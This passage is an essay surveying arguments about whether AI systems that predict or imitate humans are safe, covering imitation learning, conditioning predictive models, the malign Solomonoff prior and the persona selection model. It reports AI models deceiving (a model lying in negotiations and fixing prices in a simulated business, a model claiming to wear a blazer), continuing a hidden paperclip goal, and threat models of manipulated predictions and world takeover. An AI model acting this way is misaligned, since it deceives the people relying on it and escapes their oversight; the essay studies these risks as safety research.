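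The reply about beliefs looks weaker for language models than for imitators in general. A language model's training text includes a great deal about how developers train and release language models, so the information needed to form such beliefs is readily available. Cohen and Hutter could answer, as they do to the attention director argument, that representing these facts is different from using them to choose actions. On balance, they show that the 2019 paper does not establish deceptive alignment for imitators, but they don't rule it out.

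### Whose plan the model predicts

Another argument concerns what kind of author the imitator predicts rather than how the imitator works internally. Gwern Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* inspired this argument, which Cohen and Hutter call the character destiny argument. A model might treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It would then continue the story, and in such stories the AI often takes over the world.

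Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen unless somebody set it up. The text in the training data comes from humans on Earth, so that should usually be the better explanation. If a prompt does open such a story, the model predicts what a human novelist would write. Novelists who describe a character conquering a fictional world do not know how to conquer the real one, so the villain's instructions would not work even if someone connected the novelist's document to the internet as they typed.

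This reply works for world takeover but fails for smaller harms. A thriller writer with some knowledge of computers could write working instructions for breaking into a hospital's booking system. A model that predicted this writer would imitate a human perfectly and still return plan D. The user therefore has to specify which human the model should imitate.

The reply also assumes that the predicted author is a human. A model trained on today's internet has also seen text by AI systems, which need not share a novelist's limits. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a potentially fatal problem for anyone who relies on predictive models, because the model may predict the output of another AI, possibly a malign one, without the user knowing. They add that the concern remains even at a modest level of ability, since nobody should trust a human or a human-level AI that is doing its best to act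 as a malign superintelligence would.

The risk grows with the quality of the plan the prompt describes. The figures in the table below are invented. Suppose AI systems wrote 10% of the documents that might contain a hospital plan and people wrote the other 90%. Each row shows how often a document by each kind of author would fit the prompt, and the resulting probability that an AI wrote the plan.

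| What the prompt describes | Fit among human documents | Fit among AI documents | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good plan | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| A brilliant plan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 92% |
| A brilliant plan under a manager's name | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 53% |
| A brilliant plan dated 2015 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 18% |

Asking only for a good plan does not change the probability that the author is an AI, but asking for a brilliant plan that people almost never write makes an AI by far the most likely author. Better prediction does not help, because even a perfectly accurate predictor would give the same result.

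Hubinger and colleagues' main remedy is careful conditioning, which means writing prompts that lead the model to predict humans. The simplest such prompt names a human author, as in the table's third row. But a name is only evidence of who wrote a document, since people sometimes put their names on text that an AI wrote. In the table, half of the human documents and one in twenty of the AI documents have a manager's name on them, so an AI is still slightly more likely to be the author. Hubinger and colleagues say that extra data, such as a page's web address, would make the conditioning more reliable, though this data can also be wrong or fake.

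A date before capable language models existed is stronger evidence of a human author, since an AI could have written the document only if the date is false. But a manager writing in 2015 would know nothing of later treatments, laws or software. A user who instead asks for research results from 2040 is asking about a time when AI systems may do most of the research. Hubinger and colleagues also note that language models do not read their training text in chronological order, so a model has to infer when each document was written. They consider it unclear whether a model that learned only from past text can predict future text.

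The user can also limit the request to plans that a person could plausibly have written. In the table, this protects very well against AI authors, since an ordinary good plan is no more likely to come from an AI than any other document is. But it gives up the plans that people most want from AI. If the quality in the fourth row rose so that only one human plan in a billion could match it, a false date would again become the most likely explanation, and an AI the most likely author.

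Hubinger and colleagues hope to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from predictive models. For example, a user might have the model assume that a researcher began a long project and predict what the researcher would report a year later. The user must be able to trust the predicted author at every step of that prediction. The same applies when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a plan, because whether the final answer can be trusted depends on which reasoner the model was predicting along the way.

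Developers also add machine-written text to training on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did for its reasoning version. Such text need not be dangerous, and an AI-written plan for evening clinics may be excellent. But Cohen and Hutter's argument starts from a dataset that humans produced. If a model is trained to imitate other AI systems, and one of those systems would take over the world, then an accurate imitation could do so too.

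### What people would do with more power

If the model does predict a human, it produces harmful plans as often as people do. In the hospital example, a user who drew a thousand plans and followed every one would have a 63% chance of carrying out plan D at least once. A thousand human managers would produce D equally often, but consulting them would take much longer than sampling the model.

Choosing better humans to imitate would lower this risk. *Just Imitate Humans?* suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them text, images and videos, and recording what they type in response. They could be happy people who sincerely try to follow instructions. A program would learn how the group behaves. The developers would then stop the learning and run many fast copies, in the hope that enough of them could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

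A commenter doubted that humans, or imitations of them, would be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Running thousands of copies at many times human speed would itself be an extreme circumstance. The people in the house would have shown how they answer questions there, but not what they would do if they could outthink every government.

The discussion under Grilo's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), a forum post that shared an early version of Cohen and Hutter's paper, was mainly about this point. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought the argument for it was weak. He wrote that no human has ever taken control of humanity because no human has ever been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. There is no data about humans who suddenly acquired overwhelming power, and Barnett found it easy to imagine that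 some would use it to rule over everybody else.

Vasco Grilo replied that few people would try to become that powerful, because extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. Somebody with $10 million would do better to invest it safely than to risk it in pursuit of $10 trillion. People also usually gain power gradually, and a good imitator would too. There would probably be many imitators, which would limit how much power any one of them could gain. Grilo also thought that causing extinction would defeat part of the purpose of having power, because people want power partly so that others will praise them.

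Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks. But he thought Grilo was still confusing what people want with what they can do. He argued that many people seek wealth and power, and gain them gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could keep and spend it. He gave no evidence for this figure, and Grilo gave none for his view that very few people would take the money.

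Barnett expects imitators to be safe because he doubts that they will become extremely powerful. Cohen and Hutter rely partly on human motives, arguing that very few people would accept human extinction even after taking control. That seems true of most people, but they might still rule as tyrants, and the human record on tyranny is much less reassuring than the record on extinction.

Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, pointed out that some humans want extinction, or at least the deaths of a large part of humanity. He gave radical environmentalists as an example. Accurately imitating such a person would make an imitator dangerous. This does not refute Cohen and Hutter's claim about typical humans, but a developer who can choose whom to imitate could choose someone like this.

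Errors in the imitation might also matter. A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that imitations accurate enough to be safe would need more data and computing power than a dangerous AI, which needs only a rough prediction that people will oppose it. The post's author thought moderate errors would be harmless, because the likely errors are small and it would take an enormous one to model a person as completely indifferent to human life. The author also expected the people in charge to keep control by giving the imitations reasonable work and good incentives, since an imitation would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests.

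The reply is plausible for copies that do ordinary work, but it relies on the copies staying in situations where small differences in values have small effects. If one copy could decide how a whole country allocates medical care, a small error about how much a disabled patient's life matters could kill many people, even if the copy meant no harm.

### Following a plan without its author

A manager who writes plan B normally stays around to correct it, which is a good part of what makes her plans safe. In the third week, she may notice that the Tuesday evening clinics have no radiographer and move them to Thursday. She may drop the whole idea if the nurses' union objects. None of this is in the written plan because she did not need to write it down.

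A user who takes only the text loses those corrections. An experienced deputy following the plan would probably spot the missing radiographer too, but one who did not know why the clinics were on Tuesdays could move them to an evening when the pharmacy is closed. A computer program that followed the steps literally would not detect any errors.

The training data may also lack the corrections people make to their plans. Board minutes may record that the hospital opened evening clinics, but not the corridor conversation that stopped somebody from cancelling the wrong appointments. A good model could infer that such conversations take place, but it could not reliably predict the ones this particular plan would have needed to succeed.

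The user could instead tell the model each week what had happened and ask what the manager would do next. This is closer to imitation learning as Cohen and Hutter describe it, where the system learns what a human would do in each situation. It brings back many of the corrections, but the user still has to notice and report the right things. If they do not mention the radiographer, the model will predict what a manager who has not heard about the problem would do.

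Mistakes can also build up when the model is asked week by week. Suppose it departs from what the manager would have done in 1% of weeks. If each mistake affects only its own week, a 20-week plan will contain 0.2 bad weeks on average. But a mistake may put the hospital in a situation that competent managers rarely get into, so the model's training data contains few examples of how they get out of it. In the worst case, every week after the first mistake also goes wrong, and the average rises to about two bad weeks per plan.

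The manager makes mistakes too, perhaps more often than once in a hundred weeks. But she can recognise that the hospital is in trouble and ask for help, and her colleagues know her well enough to tell when she can't handle a problem. An imitator could also learn to ask for help if the training text shows people doing so in similar trouble. The person following the plan would also need to know whom to call.

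## What a model represents and what produces its output

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger rejects the assumption that a model which has learned a great deal about people will write plans as those people would. The case for relying on predicted human plans depends on this assumption. He compares predicting people to predicting the weather, since a system can model humans well without being human, just as it can model clouds well without being a cloud. He thinks people overlook this because humans and AI systems are both intelligent, which makes it easy to slide from "the AI models humans" to "the AI is basically a human". He expects most systems that can imitate people successfully to be complex and alien optimisation processes that happen to be good at imitation.

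The comparison shows that a good model can be very unlike the thing it models, but not that good models of people usually are unlike people. A prediction of a plan is also itself a plan that somebody can carry out, whereas a forecast of rain isn't rain. If the prediction is accurate, the user has the manager's plan, whatever computed it. Bensinger's point therefore matters most when nobody can check the prediction against what a person would have written, as with a plan for whole-brain emulation.

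### World models and generating processes

A world model is what a system represents about how the world, including its people, works. Cohen and Hutter describe it as a function that takes an agent's actions as inputs and returns the observations that would follow:

P(o | h, a)

Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is an action and *o* is what the agent would observe next. To compare possible actions, an agent needs a world model that takes actions as inputs and outputs observations, although the real world has no such inputs or outputs. Cohen and Hutter add that a model can instead output actions and observations together. A text predictor does this when it predicts both a manager's plan and the later report on how it went. The user can then condition on a plan to get the model's prediction of how it would go.

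The generating process is the computation that selects the output, whatever else the system represents. One can think of it as a rule that takes a world model and a situation and returns a plan.

Suppose a program has a perfect world model of the hospital. The model represents how often managers propose each of the four plans and how likely each plan is to meet the target as measured. The table shows four generating processes applied to this same world model.

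| Generating process | Plan it returns |
|---|---|
| Draw plans as often as managers propose them | A (hire staff) in 70% of runs, D (seize the booking system) in 0.1% |
| Take the plan that managers propose most often | Always A |
| Take the plan most likely to meet the target | Always D |
| Take the plan least likely to meet the target | Always A |

The sabotage program in the last row returns plan A, the same plan as a program that copies the typical manager, so no one could tell the two programs apart by reading the plan.

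The world model can also vary while the generating process stays fixed. Suppose a program always returns the plan most likely to succeed according to its world model. If that model wrongly represents that the IT department would block D, the program returns C (falsify the list). Another program might store a thousand old plans and return one at random. It would produce each kind of plan roughly as often as people do, though it represents nothing about patients, staff or hospitals.

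### The dispute over humans inside the model

In 2023, Jacob Cannell and a critic argued about this distinction in the comments under Bensinger's post. Cannell, who had claimed since 2015 that brains and deep learning systems are essentially alike, wrote that language models are extremely human and not alien at all. He argued that brains and language models learn from basically the same data, with similar objectives and by methods that approximate Bayesian inference, so they end up with very similar internal functions.

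The critic answered that this argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to a Solomonoff inductor. This is an idealised predictor that treats every possible computer program as a potential explanation of the data. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, defines the probability of a string as the total weight of all the programs that print it, where longer programs weigh less:

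M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that prints x

To predict the next digit, the inductor compares M for the two ways the string could continue. Suppose it has seen 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 binary digits long and keeps alternating, and the other is 13 digits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9. No real computer can carry out the full procedure, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all.

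A Solomonoff inductor could learn from the same data as people, with the same objective and perfect Bayesian inference. The critic thought it obviously would not think like a person, and found it closer to Bensinger's random plans weighted by length. To show that a network thinks as humans do, researchers would have to check that its concepts match human ones. The critic had skimmed the papers Cannell cited and thought that most of them either didn't claim that networks think like humans or didn't justify the claim.

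Cannell replied that an ideal inductor would go beyond learning similar functions and effectively recreate human brains. The programs that best explain a huge body of human text would simulate worlds in which people write it. Sampling from the inductor would then amount to reading what people in universes close to ours had typed.

The critic agreed that the inductor would contain such people but denied that this made it human-like. People do not predict each other by running exact copies of each other's brains. The inductor's explanation would also include many things other than people, all in full detail. More importantly, humans inside a model need not generate the plans that the whole system outputs. If they always did, the critic argued, any system that favoured simple explanations and learned from human data would be aligned with human values. That would contradict the orthogonality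 thesis, the claim that a system with any level of intelligence can have almost any goal.

Cannell said he had never claimed that a shared world model was enough for alignment. Humans all have human brains and still do not all share the same aims. He gave AIXI as an example.

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised by adding rewards and choice to Solomonoff induction. It chooses the action that achieves the maximum in this equation:

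V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) × [r(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here *e* is whatever the agent receives next, including a reward r(e), and the sum covers every possible *e*. The probabilities come from considering all the programs that could be turning the agent's actions into its observations, with more weight on shorter programs. V is the highest total reward the agent can expect between now and a fixed final step. The agent is separate from the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this separation with Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. AIXI has the same relation to its world, and like the inductor, it is uncomputable.

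Two AIXI agents could share a world model of the hospital and still choose different plans. If one gets its reward for a shorter list, it would seize the booking system. If the other gets its reward for treating patients, it might redesign the schedule. Cannell remarked that such agents might well end up killing each other. (Strictly, AIXI also predicts its rewards, so the two agents would disagree about those, but they could agree about everything else.)

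He then made a different case for language models. Human text already contains plans and value judgements, so a network trained to reproduce the human thought in that text learns those as well. He did not think this guaranteed alignment, but he found it much more hopeful than starting from an arbitrary reward, because developers can choose the training data. When another commenter asked about alien children raised on human television and the internet, he expected them to become mostly earthlings in alien bodies, because he put so much weight on data.

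Cannell's point about transfer is convincing for ordinary plans. To predict hospital managers well, a network must give plan D a low probability, and D is rare partly because managers think it would be wrong. Whatever the network computes, its output has to reflect that judgement. For tasks that no human has attempted, though, the output still depends on the learning method's inductive bias. The critic was right that similar data and objectives don't settle whether the network's concepts are human.

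### Three uses of one predictor

Whether the represented human writes the plan depends on how somebody uses the predictor.

The simplest way to use a generative model is to sample text from it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a person who will think for a year in a sealed room and then send out an answer. An inductor predicts the answer in advance, so its users get the benefit of a year's thought without the wait. If the person is a hospital manager whose answer is a plan, and the inductor predicts it by simulating her, the simulated manager writes the plan. A base language model has only a rough representation of her rather than a simulation, but it is used for the same purpose.

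Sampling turns a model's prediction of what someone else would do into the system's own behavior. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and describes it as quite unlike anything in human brains. A nurse, by contrast, can predict that a surgeon is about to swear without swearing herself.

The same predictor can also serve as a simulator for a search. A program uses the predictor to estimate what the waiting list would look like a year after the hospital adopted a given plan, repeats this for thousands of plans, and returns the one with the best predicted result. The predictor may represent the manager in as much detail as before, including that she would be horrified by plan D and would report it. This lowers D's predicted chance of success. But she now affects the plan only as an obstacle, and a more accurate model of her helps the search find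 a plan she will fail to stop.

A program can also combine the two by sampling many plans from its prediction of what the manager would write, then choosing the one with the best predicted result.

The predictor can also be one part of a larger agent with a memory and tools such as email. Sometimes the surrounding program gives the model a record of what has happened, has it predict what the manager would do next, and carries out that action. In that case, the represented manager still chooses each step. But an agent with its own goal might use the predictor only to forecast how the nurses' union will react, and make the decision itself. It could even have the predictor forecast what a conscientious manager would do and then ignore the result.

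| Use of the predictor | What selects the plan | What the represented manager does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling its text | The manager, as the model represents her | Writes the plan |
| Searching over actions | The search and its measure of success | Reacts to the plan |
| Agent that carries out the sampled text | The manager, one step at a time | Writes each step |
| Agent with its own goal | The agent's decision rule | Supplies information |

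Cannell and his critic disagree largely because they have different uses in mind. Cannell was describing what happens when somebody samples text from an ideal inductor, where it is fair to say that a simulated human writes the plan. The critic meant plans that an "outer system" outputs, and if that system searches or has its own goal, the simulated humans inside the model do not write them. Neither showed how closely a trained network resembles the ideal inductor.

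### When something inside the model takes over

Even when someone only samples text, a manager represented in the model writes the plan only if the model's prediction depends on her. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that a Solomonoff inductor's predictions might come to depend on beings who want to manipulate its users.

Xu lists several programs that would predict what a person types next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Another could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The inductor weighs programs only by length, so a running time of trillions of years makes no difference. A program that simulates a whole universe may even be shorter than one that simulates a single person, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions.

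To show how the shortest program can work in a strange way, Xu invents a programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call a built-in function that runs ordinary Python code. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass them.

Suppose that intelligent beings evolve in a simple universe and want influence over other universes. They realise that a short program could simulate their universe and read out one spot in it, so they simulate our world and make that spot display exactly what the manager in the sealed room types. The program that reads the spot predicts her perfectly, so it keeps its weight as the evidence comes in. When an important decision arrives, the beings change what the spot displays. The plan would sound like the manager's up to the line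 with an instruction for the hospital to install a particular piece of software.

In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die by a simple rule. Xu thinks about 16 bytes might be enough to specify the game, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading the result. For simple universes that contain intelligent life in general, Xu suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes. Describing a situation in which someone uses this kind of predictor to make an important decision might take a million bytes.

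The beings can also concentrate their efforts on the universes and decisions that matter most to them. Xu guesses that one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a version of the inductor that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these guesses, if the beings ignore everything else, their predictions get 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much weight there, which is equivalent to making their program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

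One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then turns malign must be longer than one which only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program only has to specify a simple universe, because the beings who evolve there come up with the betrayal themselves. Another objection is that beings with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a single simple universe might have most of the influence, or that a hundred equally influential ones could each act with a 1% chance.

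Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing everything he saw. Christiano explains the data by supposing that beings selected an important and exploitable world and broadcast what somebody there did. Cohen and Hutter propose leaving out the beings and treating the data as a sample from the important and exploitable worlds, drawn with the same probabilities. They consider this explanation much simpler, and it contains nobody who could tamper with the predictions.

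Cohen and Hutter also dispute what they see as the argument's starting point. Christiano observed that an ordinary explanation must specify where in our world the data comes from, which takes many digits and leaves room for a better explanation. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to find the same place, which would take just as many digits. The beings would also have to accept the resources the scheme requires and their inability to check whether it worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if demons were the simplest explanation of a dataset, people should believe in demons too.

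A weakness of their reply is that the program must define "important and exploitable" unless the explanation includes the beings, who work out what it means for themselves after they evolve. If the definition took 2,000 bits and a universe that produces the beings took 1,000, the explanation with the beings would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the one without them. If the lengths were reversed, the explanation without them would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight. Xu estimates that such a universe would take between 80 and 8,000 bits, a range wide enough to allow either result.

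*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 essay, gives another reason to doubt that the two explanations need equally many digits. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer in the world it predicts, so its observations could just as well come from inside a star. An ordinary explanation therefore needs digits to specify that the observations come from a decision maker's instruments. The explanation involving a hostile universe needs fewer digits for this, because that universe's inhabitants would only bother to simulate decision makers.

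The essay nonetheless lists many obstacles. The hostile universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly, since specifying a very late moment takes extra digits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and must care a great deal about other universes. Every important moment that passes without interference makes the hostile explanation less likely, though the fear of interference could persist for many years. The essay concludes that the argument is not obviously illogical, but that the inductor is probably not malign in practice.

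Another critic argued that the beings could not work out how to exert their influence. They could affect the ideal inductor's predictions, but no computer can calculate those predictions, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses them. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method favours programs that run quickly, and simulating a universe to predict one person's typing is extremely slow, so the beings could not affect that method's predictions. A commenter replied that a rough understanding might be enough, since an expert who wants to sway a government can guess which signals it trusts without building a copy of it.

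A commenter on the 2025 essay suggested limiting both the length and the running time of the programs. This version still has a useful guarantee that its total error will exceed that of any efficient program within the limits by at most that program's length in binary digits. Another commenter doubted that such a guarantee could rule out a hostile program, which can wait for the one occasion when a false prediction is useful to it. The doubt seems justified, because giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds only about 10 binary digits of error, so a guarantee of 1,000 digits would allow about a hundred such predictions.

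Language models are far from either version. They do a limited amount of computation for each token, far too little to simulate a universe until life evolves in it. A hospital that samples plans from a language model has much better reason to worry that the model will predict another AI's plan, a concern Hubinger and colleagues share.

### Characters and what lies behind them

In a language model, a character in the text might make the choices, or something in the network that produces the character might make them. The pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022 that a network trained on prediction is best understood as a simulator, similar to a law of physics, which determines how people and rocks move but has no aims. The same network can continue a speech by a nurse and then one by the minister who wants to close her ward. The characters have goals and make plans, but they can disappear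 when the scene changes.

Janus argued that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to a limit set by the model's own ability, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. Janus also pointed out that during training the network never influences its own prompts, so it has no direct incentive to control them.

On this view, the character chooses the plan, but an implied author may have other intentions. If a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller, the author may have included the manager's plan for the waiting list to create suspense, and may intend it to fail. The network would be predicting the author correctly, but the hospital would be following a plan that the author did not mean to work.

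In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic apply this idea to current AI assistants. They credit Janus, among others, with earlier versions of it. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training then selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to describe the Assistant, like a character in a novel, as having beliefs and goals, even if it is unwise to describe the network that way.

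On their model, if developers reward a certain answer, the Assistant should become more like the kind of character who would give it. This would explain why networks trained to write insecure code have expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, since a person who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the training did not have this effect, presumably because doing what one is asked is not a sign of malice. In another experiment, a network trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German also responded in German when told to be Pangolin, though it had never seen an example of such a response.

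Marks and colleagues also point to assistants that described themselves as human. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began another Claude model's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. They think ordinary post-training is extremely unlikely to have created that goal, so it probably came from such stories. They also cite interpretability research, which examines activity inside networks, as evidence that the Assistant draws on characters learned in pre-training.

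Some mistakes look much less human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist get it wrong. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as a poor portrayal of a human-like character.

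Both accounts hold that characters do much of the choosing. Janus described a network with no preferred character, whereas Marks and colleagues think post-training gives one character, the Assistant, a special place. They leave open whether the network also has aims of its own. On the operating system view, the network only predicts what the Assistant would do, while on the masked shoggoth view it has its own agency and plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands.

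Both views are consistent with the hospital assistant recommending a redesign of the schedule, but they differ about why it does so and what might make it stop. If the network only simulates the Assistant, a dangerous plan should come from a recognisable trait such as ambition or resentment, and developers can try to prevent it by shaping the character. If the network has aims of its own, improving the character might only change how the network behaves while playing that character serves those aims. Marks and colleagues describe a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. They ask whether behaviour like this comes from the Assistant or from something else. The behaviour alone is not enough to tell, because a ruthless salesman would do the same.

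Even if the Assistant does all the choosing, it is not a hospital manager and may choose differently from one. Given the opening of a board's minutes, a base model that predicts well will continue with the plan such a board would adopt. But a user who asks an assistant for the same minutes gets the Assistant's version of what a board would decide. The Assistant may leave out plan C because it disapproves of falsifying lists, even if real boards often do it.

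## Predicting a human and reasoning like one

To write plan B (redesign scheduling), a manager counts the patients, estimates how many a clinic can see in an evening, and checks who is free to run it. A model that predicts her plan might go through similar steps, or it might produce the same words by a process no manager would recognise. The difference matters most for a plan unlike anything people have written, because the user can't check it against human plans.

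### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Many people assume that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, set out to show that this is wrong. (GPT is the name of a family of language models from OpenAI.)

One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Computing the string takes a tiny fraction of a second, but with a good hash function nobody knows a much better way to recover the text than guessing. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The page's author only had to pick each text and compute its hash, but a model predicting the page has to recover the text from the hash. If the text is 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and a computer trying a billion a second would take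 about 630 billion years to try them all, so predicting the line requires far more ability than writing it did.

Predicting ordinary text is difficult in the same way, though less so. A model predicting the results section of a scientific paper has to predict findings that the researchers learned by running an experiment. A commenter pointed out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. A hospital's report might open with the news that the waiting list has halved, and a model predicting the next page then has to work out what could have halved it.

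Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. A manager needs no special skill to forget the radiographer, but predicting that she will forget the radiographer and not the porters takes detailed knowledge of how she works. He compares the predictor to an actress who makes exactly the mistakes of the person she plays. An actress playing the manager has to remember the radiographer in order to leave them out, so she is not as forgetful as the manager.

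He adds that people spend hours on text that a network has to predict with a fixed number of processing steps per token. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human and different from it, so it would be surprising if networks solved the task by thinking like humans.

The examples show that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, but the conclusion about how networks think needs more support. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post defends a claim about what GPTs are trained to do, while its title makes a claim about what they are. The reviewer also thought that whether networks think differently from people depends mostly on whether their task is different, not on whether it is harder. That seems right, because a harder task does not necessarily require a different way of thinking.

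The reviewer considered the question increasingly academic, because developers now train models on more than human text. Yudkowsky's argument applies to only part of the training of a model that has been through reinforcement learning.

### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the actress in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time she learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. Nobody would expect this to make her drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would tend to keep her sober, because a drunk actress might confuse one drunk with another. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predicting many people is a different task from being one person, and that a network that learns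 to do it should not be expected to become much like a human.

One objection is that people often predict an angry friend by letting themselves feel a little angry and noticing what they would do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works because people share the same basic brain structure, so each person can use their own brain as a template for someone else's. A network starts training with no such template. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event doesn't usually resemble a replay of the event, because it has to track several possible outcomes. For example, a model that gives plan A (hire staff) a probability of 0.70 and plan B 0.25 has to allow for both, while the manager carries out only one.

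The comparison works best for states that interfere with prediction, such as drunkenness or the exhaustion of a manager with a deadline. It works less well for reasoning, because an actress improvising the part of an accountant has to add up a column of figures herself if she must get the total right. Where human reasoning helps predict what people write, training does not penalize the network for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more convincing about feelings and motives, because human-sounding text is weak evidence that the network has anything similar.

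### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky's 2023 post, agreed that it is best to think of GPT as a predictor. He expected it to think in ways very unlike humans and eventually to become much smarter than they are. But he thought the training objective left open the important question of whether the model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say or *by* predicting what a human would say.

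In the first case, the model works out an answer by its own methods and uses it to predict the text. In the second, the model predicts one step of human reasoning after another. It reaches the answer because these steps lead to correct conclusions for a model, just as they do for people.

Christiano's test compares two ways of getting a forecast from a model. In the first, the model directly predicts the outcome of a news story. In the second, it predicts a person thinking step by step about what will happen next, and that person's conclusion is the forecast. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps.

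The same test would work for a hospital plan. Suppose 8,000 people are on the list, as many join as leave, and an extra evening clinic can treat 20. To halve the list in 50 working weeks, the hospital must treat 4,000 more people, which takes 200 clinics, or four a week. A model might get this right in 40% of direct attempts. If it instead predicts a manager's working and gets each of the three steps right 95% of the time, the whole chain comes out right 86% of the time. (The percentages are invented.)

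If writing out the human steps improved the model's results, the improvement might come from the extra computation that writing gives the network. To check this, a researcher could have the model write the same amount of irrelevant text before it answers. If that helped just as much, the human steps would not explain the improvement.

Christiano expected direct prediction to do better on the test in some ways, because it draws on a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, and predicted reasoning to do better in others. He thought that having models imitate human steps was the most useful way to apply them to most economically relevant tasks. The later success of reasoning models fits this expectation, although developers also train those models' steps by reward, which can make the steps less like human ones.

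He conceded that the answer is clear for a model that predicts people almost perfectly. Such a model would think in order to predict them and would gain almost nothing from following their steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models became that accurate, so only experiments can settle the question for the systems that matter first.

Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the training task meant much. Perfect prediction is far harder than being a human, but no model comes near it, and he thought that predicting text as well as GPT-4 does is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. He compared the task to a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem.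 But a program that wins a third of its games does no better than chance, and we can't learn anything about how it works from the difficulty of perfect play.

### Limited resources

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepted that text prediction isn't capped at human ability, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong to draw conclusions about how GPT thinks from the demands of its task. Brains also predict what their senses will deliver and try to reduce their errors. With unlimited resources, that task would be about as demanding as GPT's. A friend of Kulveit's analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, so his brain needed some predictive model of huge numbers of particle collisions. But people's brains fall far short of predicting everything they see, so the abilities a perfect predictor would need are a poor guide to how a real one works.

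Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to rebut the idea that a model can't surpass the text it learns from. He agreed that it would be false to call GPT's task harder if both tasks were done perfectly. This settles the dispute about whether the training text limits the model, but the inference that a harder task leads to inhuman thinking has less support than the original post suggested.

In Kulveit's view, people and networks both have to spend limited computation where it reduces their errors most. How they do this depends on what they are predicting, how they are built and what limits they have. Depending on these factors, a network may think as a human would, or it may use a highly inhuman process to predict what a human would say.

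Mistakes can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose the manager always starts from the doctors' rota and so always forgets the radiographer. A network may need the least computation to predict this if it goes through the planning in the order she does. Her typing errors, by contrast, are close to random. A network could model her fingers, but it would do better to give each error a small probability and use the computation elsewhere. Kulveit compares a mind that could foresee random mistakes to one that could foresee lottery numbers.

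### When human steps are the likely route

Christiano's and Kulveit's replies suggest conditions under which a predictor will probably reach a human plan by human steps. The first is that the training text records people's reasoning as well as their results. If hospital reports recorded only that the hospital had opened four extra clinics a week, training could not distinguish a network that divides 4,000 by 20 from one that recalls what hospitals of that size usually do. When the reports include the working, training penalizes a network that fails to predict a step.

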